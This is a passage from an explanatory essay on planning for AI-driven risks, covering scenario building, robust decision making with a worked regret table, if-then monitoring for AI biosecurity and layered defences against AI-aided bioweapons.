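The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its scenarios more systematically. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five futures, each with two endings, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The futures differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

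Work on the scenarios ran from August 2024 to April 2025. CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. It then defined each as a yes-or-no question. For example, "powerful open-weight models" is a yes if anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. "Automated AI R&D" is a yes if AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast.

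Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not see AI as urgent enough. The four exclusions that CFG describes would leave 210 combinations. CFG grouped the combinations it kept into about ten types, using its own judgement and feedback from outside experts.

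The "Plateau" scenario deals most directly with misuse. AI progress stalls in 2026, and two endings are possible. In one, cybercrime rises but large organisations defend themselves well. Nobody uses AI to create a new biological weapon, partly because specialised models still can't simulate viral mutations accurately and partly because suppliers have become more secure. In the other, the leading closed developer makes a breakthrough and an open-weight model matches it four months later. In December 2027 a research group removes the open-weight model's safeguards without making it less capable, and hackers use the modified model to overwhelm small companies and local governments.

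The story "Plateau" has already proved wrong as a forecast. AI progress did not stall in 2026, and AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn, more than a year before the wave of attacks in the story. But a security agency can still use the story to test a plan. A plan that relies on safeguards built into open-weight models fails once someone removes them, whether in 2026 or 2028.

CFG's choice of futures limits what its scenarios can show. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because it thought futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers, not because it considered the others unlikely. One of its main conclusions is that open models require strong defences against misuse. That may well be true, but these scenarios could hardly have shown otherwise. CFG also concludes that futures without major disruption are unlikely. This is a forecast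 and needs evidence about the world, and scenarios that CFG itself calls "not predictive" can't supply it.

Yes-or-no questions also don't show how close the world is to each future. A 2.9-fold speed-up in AI research would count as "no" and a threefold speed-up as "yes", though a planner would treat them almost identically. The definitions are still useful because they give analysts something to measure. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate concerns progress rather than the research process, but it suggests that the answer to CFG's question may be changing.

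### The pull of a good story

Critics object that vivid stories feel more likely than they are. Suppose the second "Plateau" ending depends on six events, and each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶). A reader who remembers the hackers and the failing local governments may think it is much more likely than that.

Scenario writers reply that they are not making predictions. Girven, a RAND researcher writing about the exercise series, says its goal is preparedness and sees the players' hesitations as data on how people reason under deep uncertainty. On this view, a scenario is useful if it exposes a weakness in a plan, even if the events it describes never happen.

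The reply is sound as long as readers use scenarios only to look for weaknesses. But a government can't fix every weakness it finds, and to choose between them it has to consider how likely each one is to matter. If its officials have rehearsed only pandemics, they may put pandemics first just because they can picture one. Several contrasting scenarios reduce this risk.

Organisations can also spoil a good set of scenarios. Popper describes how the US Department of Defense once negotiated planning scenarios that every military service had to approve. The process was so laborious and contentious that nobody wanted to reopen it, and the department stopped considering any uncertainty that the approved set had left out. Caveats also tend to disappear as analysis moves up a hierarchy, because senior officials receive summaries. Lugar's survey lost its caveats too, as people repeated its percentages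 much more widely than its warnings.

### Robust decision making

A computer can examine far more futures than a committee can write stories about. Robust decision making, the approach of Lempert, Popper and Bankes, takes advantage of this. Its basic steps are:

1. List the policies under consideration.
2. Generate many futures by varying the uncertain inputs to a model. Four inputs with ten possible values each give 10,000 futures.
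3. Calculate each policy's regret in every future. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best policy in that future, so the best one has a regret of zero.
4. Find out what the futures in which a policy does badly have in common.
5. Revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

Nobody has to say how likely any of the futures is. An analyst only has to decide which ones are plausible enough to include.

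The nuclear model of Allison and Herzog can show how this works on a small scale. The policies are ordinary and accelerated detection, and the futures are the model's three rates of AI progress. The outcome is the expected number of undetected weapons attempts in ten years. The cost of accelerated detection has to be expressed in the same unit. Suppose, for illustration, that the government considers this cost as bad as 0.10 undetected attempts. If it would pay $50 billion to prevent one such attempt, the programme costs $5 billion.

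| Attempt rate | AI progress | Ordinary: total | Accelerated: total with cost | Ordinary: regret | Accelerated: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Limited | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Fixed | Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Fixed | Transformative | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Rises when detection is weak | Limited | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Rises when detection is weak | Disruptive | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0 |
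| Rises when detection is weak | Transformative | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0 |

If the attempt rate is fixed, the maximum regret is 0.07 for ordinary detection and 0.09 for accelerated detection. The 0.09 arises in the fastest future, where accelerated detection costs the government 0.10 and brings a benefit of only 0.01. A planner minimizing maximum regret would therefore choose ordinary detection by a narrow margin. If accelerated detection cost less than about 0.09, the planner would choose it instead.

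If weak detection encourages more states to try, accelerated detection is better in all three futures and would remain so at any cost below 0.17. The planner then doesn't need a rule for weighing the futures against each other.

The choice therefore depends on whether states really respond to weaker detection, which is disputed. The government can identify this question without assigning a probability to any of the three futures. Investigating it could settle the decision, even if nobody can say how fast AI will improve.

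A planner who finds both assumptions plausible can treat the table as six futures. The maximum regret is then 0.44 for ordinary detection and 0.09 for accelerated detection, which clearly favours accelerating detection. The 0.44 is doubtful, though, because it depends on the assumption that a smaller lead for hiders deters states even when detection is no more likely.

If the attempt rate instead quadruples as soon as hiders take the lead, accelerated detection still has the smaller maximum regret, but for a different reason. In the fastest future, it delays the hiders' lead by only about four months and prevents about 0.06 undetected attempts, less than the 0.10 needed to justify it. With Disruptive AI, it delays their lead by nearly three years and prevents about 0.5 undetected attempts.

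### Finding the weak spot and revising the plan

Accelerated detection is the worse choice in one future in the table, the one with Transformative AI and a fixed attempt rate. This result also depends on the ceiling on concealment. If the ceiling were 80 instead of 120, accelerated detection would total about 0.32 including the cost, compared with 0.39 for ordinary detection. So the investment fails when AI progresses very fast, the ceiling is high and the attempt rate stays fixed. In a study with thousands of futures, analysts use software to search for such combinations.

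The planner can now design a policy that avoids the weak spot. Suppose the government builds the first accelerated upgrade, which takes a year and costs a third as much as all three, and then checks how fast concealment is improving. It cancels the other two upgrades if concealment is on the fastest path and continues otherwise. With a fixed attempt rate, this plan has no regret in the two slower futures. In the fastest, its total is about 0.42, so its maximum regret is 0.02, well below that of either original policy.

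After a year, the model's index of concealment would have risen from 20 to 24 with Limited AI, 26 with Disruptive AI and 48 with Transformative AI. The government would do the same thing on the two slower paths, so it need not tell them apart. But nobody can measure the index directly, so the check could be wrong. If the government failed to recognize the fastest path and carried on, its regret would be 0.09, the same as with accelerated detection. If it mistook the slowest path for the fastest and cancelled, its regret would be about 0.05.

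The revised plan is also vulnerable if weak detection encourages more attempts, because cancelling in the fastest future would then give up most of the reduction from 1.44 to 0.90. The planner would have to test the plan again under that assumption, and might decide to cancel only if there was also no sign of new states starting programmes.

### What regret leaves out

Minimising the maximum regret gives an unlikely future as much influence as a likely one. In the first three rows of the table, this rule selects ordinary detection only because of the fastest future. If the other two futures were equally likely, accelerated detection would have the better average result unless the chance of the fastest future was above about 36%. A planner may be confident that the chance is well below that, but applying the rule makes no use of this information.

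Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change the ranking. Suppose a third policy lowers the total to 0.05 with Limited AI but raises it to 0.60 with Transformative AI. With a fixed attempt rate, its maximum regret is at least 0.20, so the planner rejects it. But it is now the best policy with Limited AI, which raises ordinary detection's regret there from 0.07 to 0.12. The planner therefore prefers accelerated detection, whose maximum regret is 0.09, even though neither original policy has changed.

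People also still choose the model, its inputs and the range of each input. The nuclear model leaves out politics, so even ten thousand futures generated from it would include no alliance that collapses and no government that abandons its bomb for domestic reasons. The large number of futures could make the analysis seem more complete than CFG's five stories, which do include trade wars, recessions and public protests.

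These are good reasons not to follow a regret table mechanically, but the calculations are still useful because a planner can look at the whole table instead of only the maximum regret. In this example, the most useful result is the list of conditions under which each policy fails, which doesn't depend on the decision rule.

### If-then monitoring

An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, which signposts to watch and what to do when one appears. In 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed part of such a plan for AI and biology. They recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute keep checking biological data and AI tools for signs that the risk is changing. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post that quotes the recommendation, contrasts it with blanket restrictions based on what AI might one day do.

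The checks follow a sequence that starts with data, which should appear first because developers need it to train a model. If a certain kind of dataset becomes available, the agencies look for the capability it could make possible. If someone develops that capability, the agencies look for dangerous uses of it. For example, good data linking the genetic sequences of viruses to the way outbreaks spread would prompt the agencies to search for models that predict how contagious a virus is.

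That makes data an early but incomplete signpost. A company may hold a dataset privately for years before an agency hears of it, and a general-purpose model may acquire an ability without a dataset made for that purpose.

One of the proposed triggers is an AI model that can "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus that can copy itself. In December 2025, the blog post described creating new self-replicating pathogens as far beyond the tools of the time. Nine months later, Guerra (2026) wrote in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists had recently shown that AI can be used to produce novel viruses. The two statements don't conflict, because a new virus doesn't necessarily make people ill. But "predictably" has no number attached, so it is hard to say whether the trigger has been met, and two agencies could disagree about the same experiment.

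Even for a clear trigger, most of the proposal's "then" clauses call only for agencies to watch, evaluate or assess, and they don't specify what should happen if the assessment is alarming. In their RAND report on risk thresholds, Berke, Lee and colleagues do match capabilities to policy responses, but they also find that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in AI. By December 2026, the United States therefore had proposals for signposts in biology but no system for acting on them.

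### Layers for different attackers

RAND's biosecurity strategy of August 2026 (lead author Guerra) addresses uncertainty about who the attacker will be. *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) reports that the strategy divides possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state nearly as advanced as the United States in AI and biology. The strategy proposes nine measures to limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse early, and deter people from attempting it.

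No single measure works against all six. Cutting off information and materials may stop an untrained individual, but a state can produce its own. States are easier to deter because they have more to lose, while an ideologically driven group may not care about retaliation. Axios notes that the strategy also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. An attacker would have less to gain if a country could contain an outbreak quickly. This would probably deter a government with a military aim more than someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible.

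Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If three measures each stop 70% of attempts independently, only 2.7% of attempts get past all three. If the same 30% of attempts can evade every measure, 30% still get through. A state with its own laboratories might avoid controls on AI models, data and suppliers all at once, so a fourth control of that kind would do little to stop it.

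Under the strategy, AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies would also pool their warning signs, because each may see only noise on its own. Suppose one customer in a million is dangerous, and three independent warning signs are each 50 times as common among dangerous customers as among others. A customer with one sign has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being dangerous, so an organisation that sees only that sign has little reason to investigate. A customer with all three has about an 11% chance.

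Open biological data help researchers find new medicines, so restricting them could slow that work. Guerra suggests tiered access, in which legitimate scientists can still use the datasets that are most easily misused. A planner would have to count the lost research as a drawback, like the 0.10 in the nuclear example, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

RAND considers only disasters about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, a far lower threshold, so its probabilities can't be used to value RAND's measures. Many of the measures would presumably help against smaller attacks too.

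Planners can look for weaknesses in such measures before paying for them. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop at which 22 participants designed safeguards and listed what each depended on, how it could fail and what trade-offs it involved. RAND's strategy depends partly on international cooperation, since several of its measures weaken if the United States acts alone. A fuller test would score all nine measures against all six profiles, with and without that cooperation. A panel of experts could manage the 108 judgements this would take.

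### When the signpost comes too late

A signpost is useful only if it appears early enough:

warning time ≥ time to decide + time to build

According to ScholarPeer, the hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build. Suppose the signpost is the first frontier model to show a dangerous capability, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. Even if the government decided to build the defence on the day of the signpost, the six-month adaptation buffer would be far too short, and the defence would arrive at least three and a half years after the capability became widely available.

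The nuclear model has the same problem. With Transformative AI, doubling the size of the first ordinary upgrade, which is due in year 3, would achieve almost nothing. Bringing the upgrade forward to year 1 would delay the hiders' lead by less than two months.

Planners can gain time by choosing earlier signposts, but those cause more false alarms, since many biological datasets, for example, will never lead to a dangerous model. A sensible plan would respond to early signposts with cheap steps, such as drafting a law, choosing a supplier or designing a surveillance network, and leave the expensive ones until the evidence is stronger. If preparation cut the building time from four years to one, a later signpost might still be early enough.

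The time needed to put some measures in place can't be shortened that much. Guerra argues for building the layers before AI's ability to help make biological weapons becomes undeniable, or before someone demonstrates it in an attack. For the slowest measures, this means deciding now, without a signpost, using the uncertain forecasts that adaptive planning was meant to make less important.
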